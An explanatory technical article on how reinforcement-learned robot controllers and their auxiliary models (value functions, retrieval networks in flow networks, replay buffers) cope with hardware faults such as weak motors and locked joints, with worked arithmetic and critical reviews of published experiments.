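# Learned robot controllers under unforeseen hardware faults, and why pretrained auxiliary models fail

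## Robot controllers, hardware faults and auxiliary models

A robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers once wrote these programs by hand from equations of motion. For walking robots, they now often train a neural network in a physics simulator until the simulated robot walks well, then copy the network onto the real one. The network learns to control one particular body or a range of similar ones. If a motor later weakens or a joint jams, it keeps issuing commands suited to the undamaged body. Engineers also train auxiliary models alongside the controller to estimate what the sensors do not measure or to predict what comes next, and a fault can make their outputs wrong too.

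### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each time step the robot is in a state s, which includes its joint angles, speed and body tilt. The policy π(a|s) picks an action a, the dynamics T(s'|s,a) give the probability of each possible next state s', and a reward r scores the step. A real robot measures only part of its state, called the observation. An episode ends when the robot falls or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. Most algorithms weight later rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so they maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

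The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the robot keeps following its policy. It satisfies

V(s) = E[r + γV(s')],

where the average runs over the policy's actions and over the next states that T produces. The dynamics sit inside the equation, so a value function learned on one body is in general wrong for another, even if the policy stays the same.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, give a concrete case. Their robot, Kyon, weighs 68 kg and has four legs with three motors each. They trained its policy on 8,192 simulated copies at once, in episodes of up to 20 seconds, with 50 decisions a second. Each decision sets a target angle for all 12 joints, plus a stepping frequency. A simple motor controller then converts each target into a torque:

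τ = Kp(q_target − q) − Kd·q̇,

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ its velocity, and Kp and Kd are fixed gains for stiffness and damping. The reward pays mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and deducts a little for torque, energy and jerky commands. With γ = 0.97, a reward one second away counts for about 22% of an immediate one.

During training, the value network receives information that the policy does not, including which joint has failed. It can do so because it runs only in the simulator. The policy is then deployed on the robot with its parameters fixed.

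Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe this as a widely used recipe. The networks are small, with under 10 million parameters, and often work on the physical robot with no further training. One reason is domain randomization. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers randomly vary the physical parameters across many simulated robots and train one policy to do well on average across all of them. Gravina and colleagues varied the mass of each link by up to 20% either way, the torso's mass from 5 kg below to 10 kg above its nominal value, and ground friction from 0.4 to 1.0. Frey and colleagues note that the resulting policy is a compromise that isn't tailored to any single robot. Some controllers recover part of the lost performance by estimating the parameters while they run.

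Those ranges also indicate how far a fault lies from ordinary variation. Kyon's motor stiffness varied between 80% and 120% of nominal. A motor at a quarter of its strength is far outside that range, so Gravina and colleagues added faults to the training separately. They weakened a random joint at a random moment, at first to 25% of its strength and then closer to zero as the policy learned to cope.

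### What a fault changes

Take a single knee on such a robot. Leaving out noise, its dynamics over a short time step Δt are roughly

q̇' = q̇ + (Δt/I)(τ − b·q̇ − load), and q' = q + Δt·q̇',

where I is the leg's inertia, b is friction, and the load comes from gravity and the ground. Hardware faults then differ in which part of this they alter.

| Fault | Change at the knee | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
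| Weak motor | τ becomes kτ, with k between 0 and 1 | T |
| Limp joint | k = 0, and the knee swings freely | T |
| Locked joint | q' = q and q̇' = 0, whatever the action | T |
| Reduced range of motion | q' stops at narrower limits | T |
| Added friction | b grows | T |
| Lost lower leg | q and q̇ disappear; mass, balance and foothold change for the whole robot | T and the state itself |
| Sensor offset | the sensor reports q + β instead of q | the observation |

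According to Gravina and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied locked joints and loss of motor power. A walking robot can still put weight on a locked knee, but not on one that has gone limp from loss of power. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023) therefore treats the limp joint as the harder problem.

The faults also differ in how much a better policy could compensate for them. With Kyon's stiffness of 300, a target 0.1 radians away from a stationary knee produces 30 newton-metres of torque. At k = 0.25, the same target produces 7.5 newton-metres. A policy could restore the original torque by setting the target 0.4 radians away, provided the motor could still deliver it. No command can move a locked knee, so the other joints have to compensate if they can.

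Faults also cause failures on tasks the robot can still physically do, because the policy sends the wrong commands. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested π0.5, a large network that controls an arm from camera images and written instructions. On a simulated arm without faults, it completed 96.6% of its tasks. With one of the seven joints locked, the average fell to 48.4%, and for one joint it was zero. Locking a joint made some tasks impossible, but heavy friction in one joint, which leaves every position within reach, still cut the average to 55.1%.

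Sensor offsets are more complicated than their row in the table suggests. If the tilt sensor has an offset and only the policy reads it, T doesn't change. But the motor controller also reads the knee's angle sensor, and it drives the *reported* angle towards the target. With an offset β, the true knee angle settles β short of the target. The same target from the policy now puts the foot somewhere else, so the offset has changed the effective dynamics as well as the reading.

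### How often robots break

Good counts of robot faults are scarce, and they mix many causes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers a day's training run on 96 two-armed robots. In 660 robot-hours there were 30 faults on 22 robots. Nine were hardware faults, in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors, and they occurred on six robots. That is about one hardware fault per 73 robot-hours. The median hardware fault lasted 8 minutes and the longest 72. Computers and networks caused 19 of the other 21 faults, and all 30 together took up 1.3% of the robots' time.

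Unlike those robots, which had operators standing by, Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot run from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, has no one within reach during a dive. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed reports from 445 Sentry dives up to 2024, about 5,400 hours in all. Something departed from the plan on 43% of dives, but only 5% ended in an aborted mission. Hardware was the most common cause, though not the majority. The ranking of causes is less certain than the dive counts because language models sorted the reports by cause, and the researchers settled disagreements between the models.

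The parts that break vary from robot to robot. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the forearm was the top point of hardware failure on the humanoid that worked at a BMW plant for 11 months. The company redesigned the wrist electronics and cabling for its next model. It called the failures "minimal" but published no count. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found 6 to 20 hours between failures in ground robots built for search and rescue and urban combat. Those failures were most often in the control system or in the effectors, the parts that act on the surroundings.

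These figures provide little information about how often a motor drops to a quarter of its strength or a single knee locks, the faults researchers usually simulate. The fleet count, for example, groups joints with batteries and sensors. Experiments on simulated faults show what a controller can survive, but they are a poor basis for estimating failure rates in the field.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics

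A robot is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the conditions it meets in use differ from those in its training. The term covers differences in the starting states, the observations, the dynamics or the reward, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit.

For hardware faults, the most important distinction is between unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics. A self-driving car trained by day and used at night receives unfamiliar images, but it steers and brakes as before. If the car has worn tyres, the images look normal but the same braking command has a different result. Both examples follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the first kind of change a sensory anomaly, which alters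 the observations but not the dynamics, and the second a semantic anomaly, which alters the transition function T. A healthy robot with working sensors can also receive unfamiliar inputs, for example when someone shoves it into a crouch it never practised, even though its dynamics are unchanged.

When a motor weakens, the robot's dynamics change before its sensor readings look unusual. If a knee loses power in mid-stride, every reading at that instant is one that occurred thousands of times in the policy's training, so the policy sends the usual command and the knee sags. A monitor that checks each reading by itself can't detect the fault until the robot is in an odd posture, but one that compares the predicted next reading with the actual one can detect it within a step or two. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built their detector on such prediction errors.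 Comparing readings also seems to have helped in Kyon's training, where giving the policy two successive readings instead of one brought the largest improvement, presumably because measuring an action's effect takes two readings. Longer histories added little.

Changed dynamics then lead to unfamiliar inputs. Jo and colleagues locked one joint of the simulated arm for a number of steps, released it, and let the policy finish the task with the joint working again. The policy succeeded less often the longer the joint had been locked, because the arm had ended up in a state the policy had not learned to recover from, and releasing the joint did not undo that.

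### Passive and active fault tolerance

Control engineers worked on this problem long before they trained neural networks. *Review on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Scheme for Robotic Manipulators* (2024) cites a 1990 paper on fault tolerance in robot arms for use in space. In passive fault-tolerant control, the engineer designs one fixed controller that stays stable under every fault on a list. It needs no diagnosis, but it performs somewhat worse on the healthy machine and has no guarantee of stability under faults missing from the list. Active fault-tolerant control detects a fault, identifies the failed part, and if possible estimates the new dynamics. It then retunes the controller or shifts the work to other motors and sensors. This can recover more performance, but the diagnosis may be late or wrong. Training one policy on many simulated faults is close to the passive approach.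 Adding a network that estimates the fault while the robot runs brings it closer to the active approach, but makes the controller depend on a second learned model.

### Auxiliary models

An auxiliary model is a learned model that is not the policy but on which the policy, its training or its monitoring depends. Several kinds matter for robots with faults, and each supplies the answer to a different question:

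- Value function: how much return will follow from this state?
- Backward dynamics model, which goes by the name "retrieval network" in continuous flow networks, a method for learning policies: which earlier state led to this one under a given action?
- Adaptation module: judging by the last moments of motion, what are the body and the ground like now?
- Fault estimator: which joint has failed, and how badly?
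- World model: what will happen next if the robot does this?
- Gait map: how well should each stored way of walking work?
- Aerodynamic model: what forces will the air exert on the aircraft in this motion?

These models depend on the training body in different ways. A world model estimates T directly. If it learned from a healthy knee, it will predict a firm push-off where the weak knee gives a feeble one, and a planner that relies on it will choose commands that are too small. A backward dynamics model estimates T in reverse, so it has the same error. A value function adds up rewards along the paths that T generates, so it may rate a deep crouch as safe even though a limp knee would turn it into a fall. This error starts to matter when someone resumes training from the value function, which otherwise stays unused in the simulator.

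Adaptation modules and fault estimators differ because they are designed to handle changes of body, and they learn from many versions of T to tell them apart. It is less clear how well they handle bodies unlike any in the training set, but the early evidence is fairly encouraging. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a controller for a legged robot with an arm that explicitly estimates the fault. The controller was trained with weakened motors but no locked joints. In tests on six locked-joint faults, the robot stayed up in 91.1% of trials on average, and it followed its commanded motion markedly worse without the fault estimate. Locked calf joints remained the hardest case, since they affect both the leg's support and its clearance over the ground.

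## A two-joint arm whose flow network relies on a pretrained retrieval network

Continuous flow networks need a backward dynamics model to train, and researchers have tested them on a simulated arm with hardware faults. In 2026 the same researchers proposed a version that keeps relearning the backward model, arguing that a pretrained one goes out of date when the hardware changes. This explanation is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how an outdated model could do harm, but their experiments support it only weakly.

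### Choosing actions in proportion to flow

Most reinforcement learning methods search for the highest return and tend to settle on one way of doing a task. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to find a varied set of good solutions, such as a batch of candidate molecules for a laboratory to test. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and produces each possible finished object x with probability proportional to its reward R(x), so an object with reward 3 should turn up three times as often as one with reward 1.

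The name comes from a picture of water in pipes. Water enters at the starting state, divides at every state among the available actions, and drains out at the finished objects, each of which takes an amount equal to its reward. F(s,a) is the flow along action a out of state s, and F(s) is the total flow through s. The policy divides its choices as the water divides:

π(a|s) = F(s,a) / F(s).

If two finished objects lie one step from the start, with rewards 3 and 1, the start carries a flow of 4 and the policy picks the better object 75% of the time. In a larger network the probabilities come out right as long as no state leaks. For every state s',

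(sum of F(s,a) over all pairs (s,a) that lead to s') = R(s') + (sum of F(s',a') over all actions a').

Training penalises any difference between the two sides.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *CFlowNets*, adapted the method to robots. A motor torque can take any value in a range, so the sums become integrals, and the program has to estimate them by sampling. To act, it draws between 1,000 and 10,000 candidate actions at random, computes F for each, and picks one with probability proportional to the result. To train, it draws K = 100 actions and estimates the flow out of a state sₜ as

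outflow ≈ (μ(A)/K) · Σₖ F(sₜ, aₖ),

where μ(A) is the size of the action range.

The method earned higher returns than four standard reinforcement learning algorithms when moving a point to either of two goals and when reaching with a two-joint arm. It also found many more distinct ways to succeed at these tasks. It did worse at a swimming task, where a narrow set of motions earned most of the reward. The variety makes the method interesting for damaged robots, since one of the alternatives may still work when the usual motion doesn't.

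### Where the retrieval network enters

The outflow needs only values of F at sₜ itself. The inflow needs the states from which the arm could have arrived, and a simulator that runs forwards does not supply them. Li and colleagues therefore trained the retrieval network, G(s',a), on recorded transitions to estimate them. Training minimises the squared error between the estimate and the record. The inflow is then

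inflow ≈ (μ(A)/K) · Σₖ F(G(sₜ, aₖ), aₖ),

and the loss for one episode adds up the squared imbalances:

loss = Σₜ [ Σₖ F(G(sₜ, aₖ), aₖ) − λR(sₜ) − Σₖ F(sₜ, aₖ) ]².

The factor λ = K/μ(A) puts the reward on the same scale as the sampled sums. The program compares the logarithms of the two sides because flows near the start of an episode can be much larger than those near the end.

Every update of F uses the output of G, so with an untrained G the flow network would learn to balance flows from states that never led to sₜ. For this reason, G is normally trained first. Li and colleagues considered G easy to train and expected simple pretraining to make it accurate. Later updates of G are optional in their algorithm.

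They also proved that the probability of the sampled estimate missing the true inflow by a given amount falls exponentially as K grows. But the proof assumes that G returns the actual previous state. If G is wrong, a larger K only gives a more precise average over the wrong states.

G matters more to the loss than its auxiliary role suggests. The reward and the outflow depend only on the current state, so the arm's dynamics affect the loss only through G and through which states appear in the data.

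### A weak motor and a blocked joint

Suppose one time step moves a joint by k·a, where a is a command between −1 and 1. On the healthy arm, G learns that the previous angle was s' − k·a. If the motor then drops to a quarter of its torque, and the movement shrinks in proportion, the true previous angle is s' − (k/4)·a. With k = 0.1 radians and a full command, a = 1, the old G subtracts 0.1 radians, but the joint has moved only 0.025. G's estimate is therefore off by 0.075 radians, and the loss assigns the flow to the wrong state.

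The harm this does depends on how steeply F changes between neighbouring states. Li and colleagues assume that F changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance, which limits the error in this one inflow term to 0.075·L. The error hardly matters where flow is nearly uniform, but it could matter a great deal close to a target, where a small change of angle separates a good finish from a poor one.

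Retraining F alone would not fix the problem. If a flow network balanced perfectly on the healthy arm, and its reward depended only on where the fingertip ends up, its loss would stay zero in every state the arm reached after the motor weakened. With G frozen, the inflow would still come from the healthy arm's predecessors, and the reward and outflow would be the same functions of the state as before. Training would therefore not change F, and the network would keep choosing commands as if the motor had full strength. Real flow networks never balance perfectly, so further training would change F, but it would mostly improve the fit to the healthy arm.

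The example treats a command as a change of angle, which is close to what the theory of Li and colleagues assumes. In the simulated arm, however, a command is a torque, which changes the joint's velocity before its angle. A stale G's first errors would therefore be in its estimate of the previous velocity.

Joint stops cause a different difficulty, because several earlier states can lead to the same present one. If the stop is at 1.5 radians, a full command towards it brings the joint to exactly 1.5 from any starting angle between 1.4 and 1.5. No single starting angle is right, and a network trained on squared error returns roughly the average, which is 1.45 if all those angles are equally common. A full command away from the stop cannot end at 1.5, yet G still returns a starting angle for it. If G was trained when the joint could still move freely through 1.5, that angle is 1.6 radians.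 The damaged arm cannot reach this angle, but F may still assign it plenty of flow.

Li and colleagues discuss the same problem for a pendulum that swings into a wall. They suggest adding the duration of the push to the state, so that otherwise identical moments differ. They conjecture that a little random noise on the input of G might help where this is impossible, but they did not test the idea. A pendulum pressed against the wall stays where it is, which also violates their theory's assumption that an episode never visits the same state twice. Adding the time step to the state restores that assumption. *A Theory of Non-acyclic Generative Flow Networks*, by Brunswic, Li and colleagues, extends the theory to episodes that revisit states.

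### Four faults on the simulated arm

Sufiyan, Golestan and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics*, tested the method with its pretrained retrieval network on Reacher, a standard simulated task. A flat arm with two joints has 50 time steps to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The policy takes 11 numbers as input, describing the joint angles, the joint velocities and the target's position, and outputs two torques. The penalty at each step is the distance to the target plus a small term for effort, so returns are negative and closer to zero is better.

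The researchers trained each algorithm for 10 million steps on the healthy arm, then imposed one fault and trained for another 10 million, with 10 separate runs per experiment. They chose the severity of the faults by trial and error so that the task became harder but still learnable, and they kept the targets within the arm's reach. They assumed that some other system had already detected the fault.

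The comparison algorithms were PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. PPO learns only from new experience, while SAC, TD3 and DDPG, like CFlowNets, also reuse past transitions stored in a replay buffer. The table gives the final return after each fault and, in brackets, the number of steps, in millions, until the return stopped changing.

| Fault | CFlowNets | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second joint limited to ±1.0 rad instead of ±3.0 | −4.6 (0.10) | −4.9 (3.45) | −6.2 (0.50) | −7.0 (0.20) |
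| Damping in that joint raised from 1 to 5 | −4.9 (0.10) | −4.7 (4.17) | −12.2 (2.00) | −7.1 (0.60) |
| Motor strength halved | −6.8 (1.20) | −6.5 (3.50) | −9.7 (0.90) | −10.2 (0.22) |
| Outer link bent by 45° | −3.9 (0.18) | −4.9 (4.60) | −7.1 (2.30) | −5.6 (0.40) |

DDPG came last under every fault. CFlowNets and PPO finished close together, but CFlowNets settled much sooner.

The time to settle is a doubtful measure of adaptation, though. It records when the return levels off, whatever that level is, so a policy that learned nothing after a fault would get an excellent score. The final returns are better evidence that CFlowNets coped well with three of the four faults. Its return on the healthy arm was about −3.8, judging by the 79% drop that Sufiyan and colleagues calculated for the weaker motor, so the bent link barely reduced it.

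The slow recovery under motor damage is consistent with an outdated retrieval network, because halving the torque changes the correct predecessor for nearly every command. The damping result fits this explanation less well. Increasing the damping fivefold also changes the motion throughout the joint's range, yet CFlowNets settled at a respectable return within 100,000 steps.

Sufiyan and colleagues called the pretrained network an "added advantage" that may explain the fast convergence, and proposed training both networks together to make the comparison fairer. CFlowNets also had a disadvantage, because it received a reward only at the end of each episode while its competitors received one at every step. Not counting the pretraining of G, CFlowNets took 5 hours 39 minutes to run a million steps, while the others took roughly 1 to 3.5 hours. It used about 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, more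 than three times as much as any competitor.

The main results came from carrying over only the trained parameters, but in a separate experiment Sufiyan and colleagues also carried over the replay buffer from the healthy arm. This improved and steadied early learning under three of the faults, particularly in the first 100,000 steps, but worsened performance with the narrower joint range. They suggest that transitions from the healthy arm were misleading in that case, and that in the other cases new data gradually replaced the old data in the buffer. In the text, they describe the comparison as parameters alone against parameters plus buffer, but in the figure's caption they describe the alternative as a model with no prior learning, so it isn't entirely clear what they compared.

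### Training both networks together

Sufiyan, Golestan and colleagues published the proposed joint training in *WINFlowNets* in March 2026. They now treated pretraining as a limitation, because a hardware fault takes the arm outside the data G learned from. Their method trains the two networks in two phases.

1. During a warm-up of 100,000 steps, or 2,000 full episodes, the arm takes random actions. After each episode, the program trains G on a sample of the recorded transitions. F does not learn yet. The learning rate starts low, while the estimates of G are poor, and then rises.
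2. After the warm-up, F chooses the actions. At the end of each episode, the program draws a batch of transitions, uses G to estimate the inflows, and updates F to reduce the imbalance. It then updates G on the same batch, comparing each estimated predecessor with the recorded one.

Both networks train on the same replay buffer, so G keeps learning from the states the current policy visits. A pretrained G may have trained mostly on states that an earlier policy visited.

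The warm-up is a form of pretraining, done on the same arm and in the same run as the rest of training. The larger change is that G keeps training after the warm-up. The original CFlowNets algorithm allowed this as an option, but joint training does it in every update.

Sufiyan and colleagues trained each method on the healthy Reacher arm, then resumed training with a fault, keeping the method's parameters and replay buffer. They cut the motors to a quarter of their torque in one experiment and halved the second joint's range, from ±3.0 to ±1.5 radians, in the other. The table gives the return near the end of 1 million steps and, in brackets, the millions of steps until it stabilised.

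| Arm | SAC | CFlowNets | WINFlowNets | Lead of WINFlowNets over CFlowNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −7.89 (0.67) | −3.70 (0.10) | −2.39 (0.72) | 1.31 |
| Quarter torque | −9.69 (0.11) | −9.01 (0.32) | −8.25 (0.24) | 0.76 |
| Halved joint range | −6.16 (0.37) | −8.50 (0.11) | −5.25 (0.12) | 3.25 |

WINFlowNets finished first in all three conditions. On the healthy arm, it started more slowly than CFlowNets but overtook it after about 240,000 steps. PPO and DDPG reached about −9.5 on the healthy arm, but they took 3.39 and 5.20 million steps to stabilise, so a score taken at 1 million steps understates their final performance.

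The same caution applies to the bracketed numbers here. SAC settled first with weak motors and CFlowNets settled first with the narrower joint, but each ended with the worst return under that fault. The figure of 0.10 for CFlowNets on the healthy arm also probably makes it look better than it is, since Sufiyan and colleagues do not report how much data its retrieval network had already used.

WINFlowNets was unsteady for the first 400,000 steps after a fault, and the researchers advise against using it where poor early behaviour could be dangerous, such as near people. It needs even more graphics memory than CFlowNets. Its results depend heavily on the length of the warm-up, the learning rate of G and the size of the buffer, and the researchers concede that extensive tuning may be impractical when conditions keep changing. All the experiments were in simulation, and they caution that the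 results may not carry over to physical robots.

Part of the early unsteadiness may come from old data in the buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, the size used in the 2025 experiments, 80% of the stored transitions still come from the healthy arm after 20,000 steps on the weak one. For a joint that used to move 0.1 radians per full command and now moves 0.025, a retrieval network fitted to this mixture would place the previous position about 0.085 radians back (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.025), which is 0.06 too far. Even with continuous training, some error would remain until the healthy arm's data left the buffer.

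### Did relearning the retrieval network help with the faults?

WINFlowNets led CFlowNets by 1.31 on the healthy arm but by only 0.76 with weak motors. If relearning G helped specifically with faults, the lead should have grown. With the fault, WINFlowNets scored 5.86 lower than on the healthy arm, and CFlowNets 5.31 lower. The fault may have narrowed the gap by limiting every method, since an arm with a quarter of its torque might not reach distant targets in time. Even so, the result is no evidence that continued learning of G made the arm more tolerant of a weak motor.

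The lead did grow with the narrower joint range, to 3.25. This is the best evidence for the claim, but it does not fit the proposed mechanism well. Weak motors change the correct predecessor almost everywhere, while a new joint stop changes it only near the stop. An outdated retrieval network should therefore do more harm with weak motors, yet the gap between the methods was larger with the narrower range. The stop might still matter more if the policy often drives the joint into it. Relearning can also only partly fix errors near a stop, because G must give a single answer where several are correct.

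The CFlowNets score of −8.50 is suspicious. In 2025, Sufiyan and colleagues limited the same joint more tightly, to ±1.0 radians, and CFlowNets reached −4.6. That is better than both its 2026 score on an easier fault and the −5.25 of WINFlowNets. The two sets of experiments otherwise agree fairly well. CFlowNets scored about −3.8 and −3.70 on the healthy arm, and SAC scored −6.2 and −6.16 with the restricted joint. One possible cause is the replay buffer. The 2026 experiments carried it over, which in the 2025 experiments did harm only when the fault was a narrower joint range. If so, the large lead of WINFlowNets may partly reflect better handling of old data, and fixing CFlowNets might be as simple as emptying the buffer.

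SAC unexpectedly scored better with the narrower range (−6.16) than on the healthy arm (−7.89). It kept its earlier training and trained for up to a million more steps on the restricted arm, so it may have continued to improve. The limit may also have made the task easier to learn by ruling out some postures. A control run, in which each algorithm trained for the same extra time on the healthy arm, would separate these explanations. Without one, the scores after a fault reflect both the damage from the fault and the gains from extra training.

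Sufiyan and colleagues tested WINFlowNets with parts removed, but only on the healthy arm. Without the retrieval network's warm-up, the return fell from −2.39 to −8.2. With the warm-up but a separate buffer for each network, it was −4.6, worse than the −3.70 of ordinary CFlowNets, so joint training alone did not beat pretraining. For a healthy arm, these results support training G first.

It is also unclear whether the baseline's retrieval network, G, stayed frozen after the faults. The 2025 algorithm makes further training of G optional, and Sufiyan and colleagues do not state whether they used the option. The 2026 description of the baseline assumes a pretrained G but does not specify whether its training continued. If G stayed frozen, the baseline had the defect that WINFlowNets is meant to fix. If G kept learning, the two methods differed mainly in the warm-up and the shared buffer, and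 the comparison has little to do with a stale network.

Sufiyan and colleagues also do not report how accurately either retrieval network predicted earlier states on the damaged arm. One could take a trained WINFlowNets model, impose a fault, and continue training twice from the same point, once with G frozen and once with G learning. Measuring G's prediction error in both runs would directly test whether its mistakes caused the lower returns.

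## Whether to keep the old policy and old data after a fault

A robot that keeps learning after a fault can start from its trained parameters, its stored experience, both or neither. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) tested all four options on simulated robots with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. They concluded that PPO adapted fastest when it kept its parameters, while SAC did best when it discarded both. But on an arm with a frozen shoulder sensor, PPO did far better when it started afresh.

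### How PPO and SAC learn

For each joint, a PPO policy outputs an average command μ(s), and the robot draws its actual command from a bell curve around that average, with standard deviation σ. A larger σ means more varied attempts. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely by maximising the average of

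min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where ρ is the new probability density of the action divided by the old one. With ε = 0.2, PPO gains nothing further from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely, which keeps each update small.

SAC reuses the transitions in its replay buffer, so each one can influence many updates. It learns Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high Q. It also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

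Stored experience matters much more to SAC than to PPO. PPO holds only its latest batch, so keeping old data can have little effect beyond PPO's first update after a fault.

### Four ways to restart

Schoepp and colleagues tested six faults on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and a Fetch arm that moves its gripper to a target. On the Ant, they restricted the movement of a hip or an ankle, or broke a limb, which either came off or stayed attached. On the arm, the elbow slipped or the shoulder's position sensor froze. They ran each experiment 30 times.

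The clearest evidence against keeping old parameters came from the frozen sensor fault. The table shows PPO's average return, where closer to zero is better. The two figures for new parameters come from runs with and without the old stored experience.

| Training steps after the fault | Old parameters | New parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −47.50 | −23.58 and −24.65 |
| 50,000 | −47.32 | −19.96 and −20.88 |

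More training did not close the gap. PPO with its old parameters improved by only 0.18 between the two measurements, while the fresh versions improved by nearly 4. The old parameters might catch up eventually, but they showed no sign of it by 50,000 steps.

With this fault, the shoulder moved as before, but its reported position stayed fixed. A policy that had learned to rely on that reading would keep correcting for a posture the arm wasn't in, whereas a new policy could learn from the start to ignore it. This plausibly explains the result. If so, the result is weak evidence about what happens when a motor weakens, because that fault changes how the arm moves.

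The comparison also treats PPO's parameters as a single unit, including the policy network, the action spread σ and the value network that PPO uses to estimate advantages. Any of these could have limited the arm's performance, and replacing them one at a time would show which.

Sufiyan and colleagues did not test training from scratch in their 2025 experiments on the two-joint arm. They cited earlier work in which training from scratch, or keeping only the stored experience, did worse than keeping the policy. Keeping the policy is a reasonable default for PPO, but it can fail badly, as it did with the frozen sensor. For SAC, the overall result of Schoepp and colleagues favours discarding the policy.

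### A converged policy explores too little

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training makes a new task harder to learn. *Reset & Distill* (2024) found it to be pervasive when reinforcement learning algorithms learn a series of tasks. According to *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), continuing from the old parameters works well when the tasks are similar but can hinder learning when they are not, a problem that training from scratch avoids. A mild fault leaves the robot with almost the same task, so the old policy should usually be a good start, but a severe fault may require quite different movements, in which case the old policy could hinder learning.

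PPO has particular difficulty here because σ tends to shrink as training succeeds. Suppose the best command for a joint after a fault is 0.5 above the policy's average. With σ = 1, the robot tries a command at least that high about 31% of the time. With σ = 0.1, it does so about once in 3.5 million attempts. The policy can still get there through smaller changes, but only if each one improves the return. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how PPO gets trapped when they don't. In one example, PPO failed to find the actions that led around a wall, σ shrank further, and finding them became even less likely.

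A small σ has advantages too. The same paper found that PPO did better than SAC on tasks where only a narrow range of actions works, such as controlling a quadrotor, because SAC's bonus for varied actions can mislead it. Keeping σ large all the time could therefore worsen the performance of a robot with no fault.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether restoring σ after a fault is enough. They trained PPO to move a simulated seven-joint Franka arm to a target position and orientation, using 4,096 copies of the arm for 5,000 rounds. They then locked the base joint and trained for 500 more rounds. In one version, they reset σ to its initial value of 1.0 before this second phase and kept everything else. The other versions kept the old σ and received a bonus of 0, 0.001 or 0.01 for varied actions.

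Across 30 runs, the reset gave a large advantage, and with it the controller had solved the task after 100 rounds. The researchers then copied each method's policy to a real Franka arm, choosing the run with the median simulated score at that point. Each policy attempted the same 50 targets, and a perfect reach scored 0.1.

| Training after the joint locked | Average score on the real arm | Standard deviation |
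|---|---|---|
| σ reset | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Bonus of 0.01 | −0.009 | 0.030 |
| Bonus of 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.031 |
| No bonus | −0.013 | 0.031 |

The real-arm test used 50 targets but only one policy per method. Although the four policies clearly differed, the 30 simulated runs are better evidence about the methods. Together, the results show that an old policy network can be worth keeping even when PPO fails to adapt it without the reset, which discards only one number.

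A small σ also makes learning less stable. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the size of PPO's gradients grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of its objective at least as fast as 1/σ². Their measurements on the simulated arm roughly matched these rates. At these rates, cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 would multiply the gradients by about 10 and the curvature by about 100, other things being equal, so an update as large as those that worked early in training may overshoot.

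On the Slippery Ant, a version of the four-legged robot task in which ground friction changes every 2 million steps, the robot needed both stable updates and continued exploration. Ordinary PPO eventually collapses on this task. Shrinking its updates in line with σ² prevented the collapse, but the return levelled off just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for better methods. When the researchers instead made σ follow the course it took under one of those methods, ordinary PPO performed about as well as that method.

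It isn't known whether a small σ caused the failure with the frozen shoulder sensor. One could test this by repeating the experiment with the old parameters and a reset σ. If the return rose towards −20, exploration would have been the main problem, but if it stayed near −47, the old networks would be the more likely cause.

### Old transitions teach wrong values

SAC explores more, but its replay buffer can keep teaching it about the healthy robot. It trains Q towards the target

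r + γV(s'),

where r and s' come from a stored transition and V(s') from its current value estimates, including the bonus for varied actions.

For example, a healthy robot in a crouch might push hard with one leg, earn a reward of 1 and reach a standing posture worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the target for Q is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. After the leg weakens, the same push earns no reward and leaves the robot in a posture worth 2, so the correct target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The old transition still contains the reward of 1 and the standing posture, so every time SAC samples it, the update pulls Q back towards 10.

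If 80% of the stored examples of this push come from the healthy robot, Q settles near 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 8.36. Suppose shifting weight to the other legs is worth 5. SAC will still favor the push until old examples make up less than 39% of the total. A full buffer of a million transitions that replaces the oldest first would need about 610,000 new steps to reach that point, assuming pushes are equally common in the old and new data.

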